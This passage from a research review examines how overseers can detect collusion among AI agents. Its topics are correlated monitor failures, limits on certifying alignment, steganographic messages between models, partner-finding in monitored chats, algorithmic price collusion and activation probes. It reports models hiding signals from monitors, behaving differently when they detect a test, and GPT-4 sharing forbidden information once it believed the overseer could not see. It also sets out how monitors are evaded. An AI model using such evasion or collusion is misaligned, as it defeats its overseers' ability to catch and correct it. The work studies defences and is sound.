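so a correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%.

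A shared blind spot also limits how much adding checks can help. Suppose each check misses 30% of cases, including the same 10% that no check can detect, perhaps because the agent never wrote down the incriminating thought. If the checks err independently on the remaining cases, two together miss about 14% and three miss 11%, and adding more can never bring the miss rate below 10%. If all their errors were independent, three checks would miss only 2.7%.

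The operator also has to decide what to do when the checks disagree. If either alarm triggers an investigation, two independent checks with 1% false-alarm rates will flag nearly 2% of innocent runs. Requiring both alarms cuts this to 0.01%, but the pair then catches only 49% of real cases.

Different models that read the same text can easily make the same mistake. In one of METR's runs, OpenAI's o3-pro had to copy the words "password is ladybird dragon slug" into a file while trying to get a password out of a smaller model. It sent the phrase to the smaller model as a guess, then saved it in the file under "Candidate passphrases". Every monitor gave the run a low score, so adding more monitors of the same kind would not have helped.

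Checks that read different material are less likely to fail on the same case. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built found nothing when the Bird Labs model denied its goal to free users. A monitor that read the same model's advice to business customers could have detected how often it recommended one cloud company. Conversely, a probe may detect a lie in a message that looks innocent to every reader.

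### Would AI monitors side with the agents they watch?

Companies use AI monitors because agents produce far more text than people can read. If those monitors acted to protect the agents, they would all fail on the same cases, and the arithmetic above would not be a reason for confidence.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent AI systems from colluding. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) addressed the common worry that very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. He returned to the argument in 2022, and later in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

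In his account, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and all know that these conditions hold. It gets harder with more systems, more varied training and goals, and narrower channels between them. It is also harder if each system makes a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and if one defector can expose the rest.

The last condition can make a large difference. Suppose a conspiracy fails as soon as any monitor reports it, and each monitor independently has a 20% chance of doing so. Ten monitors would all stay silent about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and twenty would do so about 1% of the time. Monitors that aren't trustworthy individually can therefore still be effective as a group, as long as their failures aren't too closely correlated.

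Drexler also argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Competing models produce better proposals, and separate critics find more faults in them. People would choose a proposal with advice from other AI systems, specialized agents would carry out its steps, and still other systems would oversee the work. He is arguing that workable designs can resist collusion, which is a much weaker claim than that any group of AI systems will police itself.

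Critics reply that AI systems with very different goals could still cooperate to stop people from switching them off, since both may prefer to stay on. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* defends this conclusion. It treats the argument that good reasoners will come to reason alike, which would help them predict one another, as plausible but unnecessary to its case. Narrow channels are also hard to maintain when agents work over the internet.

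Copies of one model are a harder problem for Drexler's argument, because they may have the same aims and can coordinate without communicating. If twenty copies always make the same choice, the chance that they all stay silent is 80%, rather than the 1% it would be if they chose independently. A designer can allow for this by counting all the copies as one witness and using a different model as the critic. But a different model may be less independent than it seems, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

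Copies of an AI system can't agree on a story about events that only some of them have seen unless they can communicate. Nanda suggests exploiting this by questioning many copies while they can't coordinate and looking for inconsistencies in their answers.

There is a little evidence that models don't, by default, cover for other models from the same developer. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to read GPT-5's visible reasoning, and those monitors caught 80% of the successful side tasks. But the monitors had nothing to gain from staying silent, so the result shows only that sharing a developer doesn't automatically make models cover for each other.

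The attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 700 OpenAI agents, is less reassuring. Albergotti (2026) concluded in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the hope of using AI to counter rogue AI had failed a real-world test. But the attack was a weak test of Drexler's proposal, because the agents came from one company, were taking part in an evaluation and had found a way to communicate. These are close to the conditions under which he expects collusion. The large number of agents offered little protection, because an attack of this kind can go ahead even if some refuse to join.

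## The case that no inspection can certify alignment

Supporters of interpretability and supporters of text monitoring disagree about which tools to use, but both expect better tools to give more assurance. Several theorists argue that this assurance has a limit, and that no inspection could ever certify that a model is aligned. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, explains certification using the example of a sorting algorithm. Programmers trust the algorithm because they can prove it will put every possible list in order, which is much stronger than knowing it has sorted many lists correctly so far.

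The arguments rest on the limits of testing, the difficulty of computation and the vagueness of human goals. Each rules out something different, and some rule out less than the paper's title suggests.

### A model that behaves well in every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an evaluator can infer from behaviour alone. Let H be all the interactions a model could have, and H_E the ones that can occur in an evaluation E. A model with underlying aims θ takes action a with probability π_θ(a | h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is any clue that a test is under way, such as the wording of the prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

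- The evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, so H_E leaves out part of H.
- Models are flexible enough that their behaviour can depend on z.
- Some pair of different aims, θ and θ′, produces the same behaviour throughout H_E and different behaviour outside it.

It follows that for every possible set of test results D,

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

so no test based on E can reveal which aims the model has.

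The proof starts with the probability of a test conversation, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves. This product is the same for both models because the evaluator follows the same protocol with each and they respond in the same way. So if θ is aligned and θ′ misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, their scores will have the same distribution however often the evaluator repeats the tests.

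The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the second, because two models that agree on every test and differ elsewhere will look the same whether or not they can recognize a test. Recognition matters in practice because new tests may contain the same clues as the old ones, so adding more may not help. Whether training produces models like θ′ is a question for experiments.

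The first of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations is a simulation in which agents had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Every test layout had blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in simulated deployment did. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut whenever it saw too few guardrails. In testing, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%, across 100,000 runs each. In deployment, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

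The other demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. About 1,500 training examples taught it to output the label "refuse" if the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" if it announced deployment. The model got every label right on new user requests when the announcement used the wording from training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcement, the model was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and usually gave no valid label. It chose "comply" in only one of the 1,440 reworded deployment cases.

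So the model had learned to react to particular phrases and could not recognize tests in general. Santos-Grueiro argues that because this behaviour was easy to train, a bias toward simple solutions won't prevent it. But rewarding a model for switching will naturally make it switch, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training. Better evidence comes from models that recognize tests without having been taught to, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test.

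The paper also has a result that is more useful to people who design tests. Let I be the amount of information a model has about whether it is in a test or in real use, and V the largest difference this can make to the probability of any kind of action. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If tests and real use are equally likely, a clue that perfectly distinguishes them gives I ≈ 0.69. Guaranteeing that V stays under 1 percentage point requires I < 0.00005. Tests that closely copy real traffic might get near this. But the bound limits only how often the model's behaviour changes, and one rare change could be catastrophic.

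### How much testing would be enough?

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses cases where the situations that trigger bad behaviour are rarer in tests than in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely without snow and then sold in a snowy region. If triggers make up a share ε of test cases, an evaluator needs about 3/ε random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one. For a trigger that occurs in 1 test in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests.

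The evaluator may also want to estimate how much harm the model will do in use. Suppose triggers make up a share δ of real use and each adds an amount of harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1. With m random tests, the expected error of any estimate is, in the worst case, at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If δ is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is again 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 tests leave an error of at least 11 percentage points. If the tests never include a trigger, ε is zero and running more tests does not lower the minimum error.

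Both papers treat these limits as a reason to look inside the model. Santos-Grueiro notes that two models may behave identically in a test but compute their answers differently, and that recorded activations could reveal the difference. The theorem about behaviour is therefore not an argument against interpretability. Srivastava calculates how many samples an evaluator with a probe would need, but assumes the evaluator can also sample real use. Such an evaluator may not need a probe, because the harm may be directly visible.

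A similar problem can arise with activations, though. A neuron that stays inactive throughout a test does not affect later activations, even if it would cause harm in some other situation. An evaluator would have to find it in the weights. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can give certain kinds of model behaviours that no efficient method can find, even with access to the weights. That result concerns deliberate sabotage, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to hide a behaviour so well by accident.

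### Proving that no input causes harm

An evaluator who has the weights could try to prove that no input will produce a given behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results on how hard such proofs are.

A simple case is a network of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can check quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can verify such properties quickly for every network.

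Katz and colleagues also showed that this need not prevent useful proofs. Their algorithm postpones guessing whether each ReLU is active, and often the equations leave only one possible answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports that in many cases the algorithm needs no guesses. They tested it on neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes 45 of these networks with 300 ReLUs each, so a single network had up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Katz and colleagues still proved several properties, including that small changes to certain inputs would not change the advice to the aircraft.

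NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and trained networks may be much easier to check. That is encouraging for small networks, but a network with 300 ReLUs is tiny compared with a modern language model. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have addressed transformer verification only "sparingly so far".

The known results for transformers are also worse. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each token draws information from exactly one other token. They asked whether such a transformer accepts any input, which is the question a safety evaluator wants answered if "accepts" means "responds with a harmful action". They proved that this question is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can answer it in less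 than doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof relies on small transformers that can check whether a text is a correct count up to an enormous number. As N grows, the transformer grows only moderately, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^N) tokens. For N = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens, which is too long for any real model to read. So the proof doesn't establish the same difficulty for models with a limited context window. Trying every input is still infeasible for these models, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

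Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't count so high and would therefore be easier to verify. They also leave open whether ordinary training can produce such compact counters.

For computer programs in general, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always give the right answer. Suppose a tool could determine whether any program will ever delete a file. A user could give it a program that runs some program P that deletes no files, waits for P to finish, and then deletes a file. The tool's answer would show whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

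Agarwal applies Rice's theorem to idealized transformers that can carry out any computation, but acknowledges that it doesn't strictly apply to current language models, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. An agent that runs code and stores files is closer to a general computer, although its memory is finite too. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works on every program. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed to make proof easy.

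Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and calls its complexity results and other arguments an "airtight case" that alignment is impossible. But the difficulty of verifying alignment can't establish that it is impossible, because a model may be aligned even if nobody can prove it. Großmann is more careful and describes the complexity results as worst-case limits that do not make every property of every system hard to check.

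### What a fast check has to give up

Agarwal argues that an ideal verifier, one that is sound, complete and tractable, is impossible if alignment means good behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned model, and a complete one certifies every aligned model. A tractable one runs in a reasonable time, which grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

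A verifier can have any two of soundness, coverage of all inputs, and speed. Reluplex is sound and complete for the properties it handles, but may take exponentially long. Other tools give quick and reliable guarantees, but only over a limited range of inputs. A verifier that approves every model is fast and never rejects an aligned one, but it is useless because it also approves every misaligned one.

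The argument that a verifier cannot be sound, fast and complete rests on the limits of finite evidence. Agarwal illustrates it with a toy system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give identical answers to all nine, so a sound verifier has to reject both, including the aligned one. In general, n queries leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier fails in the same way if the alignment cutoff is in the middle of that gap.

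However, a verifier that knows the boundary is 0.05 can tell the two systems apart with one query, x = 0.05, and one that can read θ needs no queries. Agarwal presents the result as a limit on every fast verifier, but the proof covers only verifiers that learn about a system by querying it. For those verifiers, it supports much the same conclusion as Santos-Grueiro's theorem. The obstacle for verifiers that read the weights is computational difficulty.

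*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the three-way conflict to finite settings, but notes that many individual specifications may still be easy to check. These results, if correct, rule out a fast, universal verifier that never approves an unsafe model and never rejects a safe one. A developer could manage without completeness, because a verifier that approved only a few models, all of them safe, would be very valuable even if it failed to recognize many safe ones.

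### Human goals are not a specification

All of this assumes that someone can write down what "aligned" means, which Großmann doubts. A person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different things, and a model can follow one while violating another. People also disagree, and combining their views can fail even when each person's view is consistent. Suppose three people rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority prefers another. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a more general proof that, under realistic limits on learning, no method of combining preferences satisfies certain natural conditions of fairness and independence.

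The standard for alignment can also change, because social norms shift over the decades and AI systems may help shift them. In Großmann's example, people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them act independently, in which case the agents would have altered the standard by which people judge them.

Judging a model by the consequences of its actions doesn't solve the problem. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, people would probably have considered it aligned. If transformers later did great harm, the same action might look misaligned in retrospect. Großmann therefore wants evaluators to define the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

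One reply, from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles that people choose through a fair process, so that nobody has to identify the correct values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

In my view of the evidence, the argument succeeds against a certificate of alignment with human values as a whole.

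No amount of computing power or access to internals would supply the missing definition. But an operator can often specify something narrower, such as which files an agent may change or whom it may contact. Defining collusion as coordination toward an outcome the operator hasn't approved requires only a clear account of what the operator approves. Arora found that many organizations haven't written such an account, but they could write one.

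### Certifying smaller claims

Even with narrow guarantees, an action certified as safe under each of two errors separately may be unsafe if both occur. *CAGE* (2026) examines this problem for agents that act on information from tools, which may contain errors. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $100 from one type of account and up to $85 from another. It plans to pay $80 from the first type, but the tool may have understated the amount by up to $10 or reported the wrong type of account. If only the amount is wrong, the payment is at most $90, which is under the $100 limit, and if only the account type is wrong, $80 is still under $85. If both are wrong, the agent could pay $90 from an account with an $85 limit. Separate certificates for each error don't rule this out, so the verifier has to check the errors together.

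Guarantees also depend on assumptions about the world. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would combine a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. Großmann objects that these guarantees would hold only if the model of the world were accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in open and changing environments.

When a safety claim can't be proved, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating it as a conjecture that has to survive severe attempts to refute it. On this approach, the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than the 99.9% it passes. Many uses don't need perfect behaviour, but Großmann warns that rare failures accumulate. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

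Großmann also argues that a guarantee for each agent would not automatically extend to a group of them. The studies cited in support don't establish that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with, so they can't prove this. But as in the payment example, checking each agent alone doesn't cover what the agents do in combination.

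## Whether messages alone can reveal hidden coordination

An overseer who suspects collusion will probably start with the messages the agents send each other. Cryptographers have worked on a version of this task since the 1980s, when Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. The agents correspond to two prisoners who want to plan an escape, and the monitor corresponds to a warden who reads every note they exchange and will stop them at the first sign of a hidden message.

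### When nobody can detect a hidden message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary notes (the cover text) and P_S the distribution of notes that carry a hidden message. The message is perfectly hidden if

P_C = P_S

Every possible note is then exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one. Reading a note therefore gives the warden no information about whether it hides a message, however much skill or computing power the warden has.

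If the two distributions differ slightly, their relative entropy measures the difference:

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

D is zero only when the distributions are equal. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner has at least a 2^(−D) chance of missing a hidden message. For D = 0.1, that minimum is 93%. But D adds up over independent notes, so after 100 of them it is 10 and the minimum falls to about 0.1%. A warden who sees enough notes may therefore be able to detect any hiding that is less than perfect.

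Cachin's basic model assumes that the prisoners share a secret key, that the warden reads the notes but doesn't alter them, and that everyone knows what ordinary notes look like. He warned that the model is only as good as its description of real messages. For example, encrypted notes that look exactly like random characters would be perfectly hidden if prisoners normally exchanged random characters, but no warden would allow prisoners to send such notes.

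Language models make the condition easier to meet. They sample each word from a probability distribution that software can compute exactly, so a colluding agent could obtain P_C. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that text from such models can carry secret information without leaving any statistical trace.

A monitor may not know P_C, though. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that, for a model's written reasoning, collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples have no hidden content. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign of hidden content. OpenAI's o3 model has produced reasoning full of odd word choices, and it is unclear whether they were a code or a harmless side effect of training.

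### What language models could hide in 2024

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills needed to hide messages. In their group test, GPT-4 agents coordinated without alerting the overseer about 26% of the time. The models couldn't use the more advanced techniques, and the researchers concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk. They didn't expect this to last, because better models seemed to give the colluding agents an advantage even when the overseer was equally capable.

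Researchers also gave GPT-4 inside information about a company and told it not to share this with a user who wanted investment advice. GPT-4 refused to share the information until it had a private convention with the user that it believed the overseer didn't know, and then it shared it. This was a single case study, but it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on being watched.

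In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew and colleagues studied how hidden communication can emerge in training. Anwar and colleagues describe the communication in that study, where models train against an overseer, as arising more "organically" than in experiments that prompt or train a model to use a particular code.

The usual defence is to paraphrase each message before delivering it. A twentieth-century censor did the same to a telegram, changing "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original wording carried a hidden meaning.

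Paraphrasing can destroy a code that depends on a message's wording, but not one that depends on what the agent chooses to say. If an agent could reasonably make any of four remarks, its choice can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits however the monitor rewords it, which is enough to pick one of four bidders to win an auction. Motwani and colleagues prove the general version of this limit. A monitor could also change what the messages mean, but that would interfere with the agents' legitimate work.

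Experiments with paraphrasing have had mixed results. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) notes that paraphrasing limited one set of codes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. But when Mathew and colleagues optimized one-bit signals against paraphrasers, the signals still got through more than 90% of the time on a set of maths questions. One bit may be enough for two bidders to collude.

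### Watching what the partner does with the message

A hidden message is only useful if it changes what its receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare how much a message helps two readers, a receiver who may know the code and a trusted agent of similar ability who doesn't. Suppose a message raises the receiver's success rate on a programming task from 50% to 80%, but the trusted agent's only from 50% to 55%. The 25-percentage-point gap between these gains suggests that the receiver got something from the message that the trusted agent couldn't see. The comparison requires no sample of innocent text, but the two readers must be well matched, because a weaker trusted agent would also benefit less from an honest message.

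This gap measures what a reader could extract from a message, but the partner might never act on it. Denamganaï's test, published in October, measures the partner's own decisions. It uses the log of a finished run to replay the prompt that the partner received, once with the original message and once with a paraphrase. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions or notes. If the partner is using a code in the wording, the paraphrase should change its decisions but not the outsider's.

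The size of the reaction is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each action. Suppose the partner either holds or lowers its price. If it held 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the paraphrase, the distance would be ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Denamganaï subtracts the variation expected from chance, then subtracts the outsider's score from the partner's.

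He tried this in simulated auctions with three sellers and three buyers, all running on a DeepSeek model. In four of the five kinds of market, two of the sellers had a secret agreement and a bonus that depended on their joint profit. In two of those four, they also had a code: one seller used a feature of its wording to signal whether the other should hold or lower its price. A separate model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the messages of either that seller or every seller and judged whether any sellers were colluding.

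| Kind of market (10 of each) | Partner's reaction minus outsider's (95% interval) | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
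| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 (same 10 markets as the row below) |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 (same 10 markets as the row above) |

The replay test detected the code each time it was present, and its score stayed near zero when it was absent. The monitor given one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. The monitor given every seller's messages flagged 35 of the 40 colluding markets (88%) and 9 of the 10 honest ones (90%), so its flags did not help distinguish the two groups.

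Those nine false alarms are partly understandable, because the sellers in the honest markets talked openly about price floors even though they had no instructions to collude. A competition lawyer might well have flagged them too. The monitor's clearer failure is that it never named the two sellers who had the secret agreement.

The replay test can't detect codes carried by meaning, and it missed the sellers who had a shared bonus but no code. It also detects any private channel, so two honest agents with their own shorthand might trigger it. If the convention is in the model's weights, the outsider has it too, and the gap the test measures shrinks. This was also an easy case, since the researcher wrote both the code and the messages, and the sellers didn't know about the test.

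### Finding an accomplice in public

Both tests assume that the colluding agents already know each other. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, studied agents that first have to find a partner. They put three, five or seven agents in a simulated office chat about a payments project and secretly told two of them to find anyone else with the same role. Neither knew whether a partner existed or who it was. The two could communicate only in the public chat, where a monitor read everything and the ordinary agents were told to report suspicious behaviour. Each could privately name one suspected partner, and the pair succeeded if they named each other within 15 rounds. With N agents, random guessing would succeed 1/(N − 1)² of the time, which is 25% for three agents and 2.8% for seven.

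Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 70% of the three-agent trials and 37% of the seven-agent trials without any advice on how to signal. Its agents signaled by reusing distinctive terms, returning to one topic or proposing arrangements that needed two people. If a colleague took up the cue, they treated that colleague as a likely partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. Claude's private notes often showed it holding back because of the risk of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself.

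Claude could do it, however. When the researchers advised the agents to use vague remarks that fitted the task, Claude succeeded in 90% of three-agent trials and 60% of seven-agent trials. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 43% and 3%. The researchers told the agents to collude in every case, so the study doesn't show that agents would look for accomplices on their own.

No ordinary agent reported anyone in any trial. The researchers also ran nine monitors on the transcripts, using three models. Some scored each message alone, some kept notes as they read, and others read the whole conversation at the end. On the Gemini pairs that had received no advice, the monitors' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary agents, they caught between 17% and 45% of successful pairs.

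Even 17% overstates how well the weakest monitor performed. A pair counted as caught if the monitor flagged either member, so flagging 5% of agents at random would catch nearly 10% of pairs. A 5% false-alarm rate per agent is also high. If errors were independent, the monitor would flag at least one agent in about 30% of chats among seven honest agents.

A Gemini monitor that read the full conversation caught 82% of the Gemini pairs that had received advice on how to collude but only 22% of those that hadn't. Tests that tell agents how to collude may therefore make monitors look better than they are. When the researchers described the likely signals to the monitors, detection of the unadvised pairs rose only to between 27% and 54%.

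In a second experiment, one agent proposed to another, openly or vaguely, that they both take money from a third. A monitor read the proposal and could fine the sender. The monitors recognized vague proposals as attempts at collusion in 81–99% of their written explanations, but imposed smaller fines for them than for open ones. When they held back, they cited the sender's ability to deny the meaning. The accomplices went along with vague proposals nearly as often as with open ones.

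An operator could address this reluctance by requiring less evidence to start an investigation than to impose a penalty. This would help much less in the office chat, where a lower threshold would mostly flag more innocent agents.

### When the agents belong to different companies

Denamganaï's test needs the partner's prompts and a copy of its model. An overseer may have neither when the agents belong to competing companies. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a detector for this situation that uses only messages, tool calls and timing. It checks whether an agent's messages help predict the outcome across many runs, such as who wins an auction, and whether the pattern disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. The detector combines these checks with measures of unusual wording, timing and tool use, and sets its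 threshold from honest runs.

How well this works is unknown. The August paper contains no measured results, and Ghanem labels its figures as placeholders for experiments still to be run. It does give a limit that applies to any detector with the same view of the agents:

recall ≤ F + √(D/2)

Here F is the false-alarm rate and D is the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour, now calculated with natural logarithms. If colluding agents keep D at 0.005 and the operator accepts 1% false alarms, the best possible detector catches at most 6% of cases of collusion. If the detector receives only an independent quarter of the messages, the limit falls to about 3.5%.

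Pooling records raises the limit on recall. Over 100 independent decisions, D would add up to 0.5 and the maximum recall would be 51%, although a given detector may not reach it. An overseer therefore gains a lot from keeping logs that follow the same agents across sessions. Ghanem expects agents that spread a message over several sessions to evade detectors that start afresh each time. He also notes that tools that accept only fixed formats leave less room for hidden signals than those that accept free text.

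### Collusion with no message to find

In tacit collusion, a monitor has no messages to read. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms needed to see only the market to learn, consistently, to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

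Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended this work to language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their pricing agents also reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related result in which language-model firms with long-term memory divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

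Reading agents' reasoning helps detect collusion only some of the time. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated an intention to cooperate, so a monitor could have caught it. But the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level, so an agent can explain each price honestly and still be part of a pattern that harms buyers.

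The alternative is to look at outcomes. A common index divides the sellers' profit above the competitive level by the extra profit a monopoly would make. If competition would yield a profit of 100, a monopoly 150 and the sellers make 140, the index is 40/50 = 0.8. This is easy to calculate in a simulation, but in a real market someone has to estimate the competitive profit from costs and demand, which outsiders rarely know well.

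High prices also have innocent causes, so a better test is how the agents respond to each other. An auditor who can rerun them in a simulated market could force one to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates and then returns to the high price. High costs would not easily explain that pattern.

Theory also predicts where to look. Suppose each seller earns 5 per round by keeping prices high, 8 in the round when it undercuts the other, and 3 in every round after that. If a seller values next round's profit at δ times this round's, keeping prices high pays when

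5/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

which means δ must be at least 0.6. An agent with a δ of 0.5 will undercut its rival however patient the rival is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) accordingly predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. Theory and laboratory experiments also find that it gets harder with more sellers, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), while most research on pricing algorithms covers only two.

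The same paper reviews evidence from real markets. Where two German petrol stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits collusion better than it fits the software simply making each station more efficient. Other work in the review found that when one seller has faster pricing technology than its rivals, all of them charge higher prices, so higher prices after a firm adopts an algorithm don't prove coordination.

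The operator's approval is a poor test of collusion between pricing agents, because a company may be happy with an agent that keeps prices high. Buyers pay those prices, and the overseer with a reason to object is a competition authority, which would normally see prices long before it saw anyone's prompts or activations. The authority can therefore use outcome tests, but these work only when collusion visibly changes the outcome. For example, two AI reviewers that trade favours on a few submissions might leave the average score almost unchanged.

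## Detecting a colluding group from the agents' activations

An overseer who runs the agents can look at their activations as well as their messages. A probe can score each agent by how closely its activations resemble those of known colluders. The overseer must then combine these scores into one decision about the group, without knowing which agents might be colluding or how many.

Judging each agent separately ignores evidence from the rest of the group. Suppose honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a group of four honest agents, at least one scores above 1.5 about 24% of the time, but two or more do so only 2.4% of the time. Two moderately high scores in a group are therefore much more suspicious than one.

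Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test detectors that combine evidence in this way. They published it in April 2026, and a much larger revision later that year added a statistical framework called HELIOS. In HELIOS, a group colludes if its members have communicated, even through intermediaries, and all of them take an action that the operator considers harmful. Ideally the researchers would also require proof that the messages caused the actions, but that would mean rerunning the agents without the messages, which an overseer can't always do.

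### Committees, sabotage and blackjack

NARCBench's training set has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, insurance and sport. Four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. Each scenario runs once with four honest agents and once with two of the four colluding. The colluders have secret instructions and a private channel. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients will receive a liver. The medical evidence favours Patient A, but the hospital's largest donor wants Patient B to have it. The colluders have to argue for Patient B on medical grounds without mentioning the donor.

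The researchers tried to keep the probe from learning superficial cues. They wrote each scenario separately, described the private channel in different ways (a Slack message, a conversation on the stairs) and gave some honest agents aggressive personalities, so that forceful language wouldn't identify a colluder. They also discarded runs in which the supposed colluders ignored their instructions, which left 36 of the 50 collusive runs.

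Six other tasks test whether the probe works outside committees. In one, an agent submits code with a security hole and its partner writes a thorough-looking review that mentions only cosmetic faults. In another, a programmer plants a flaw and a tester writes tests that avoid it, to get it past the reviewer and the engineer who releases the software. In the other four, two agents promote a stock they secretly own, slip a biased entry into a knowledge base, leave inconvenient studies out of a research report, or gradually slant a news story. Each task has six versions, each run with and without collusion, for a total of 72 runs.

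The last task is blackjack. One agent counts cards and uses casual table talk to tell its partner when the odds are good, and the partner adjusts its bets. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 sessions. In one session, a complaint about the weather meant the count was bad, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant it was good. The codes worked reasonably well. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, compared with roughly zero for every other player.

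### Combining the scores

The researchers trained a linear probe on the committee runs to separate colluders from the honest members of the same committees. They then compared five ways of combining the results for a group of four.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
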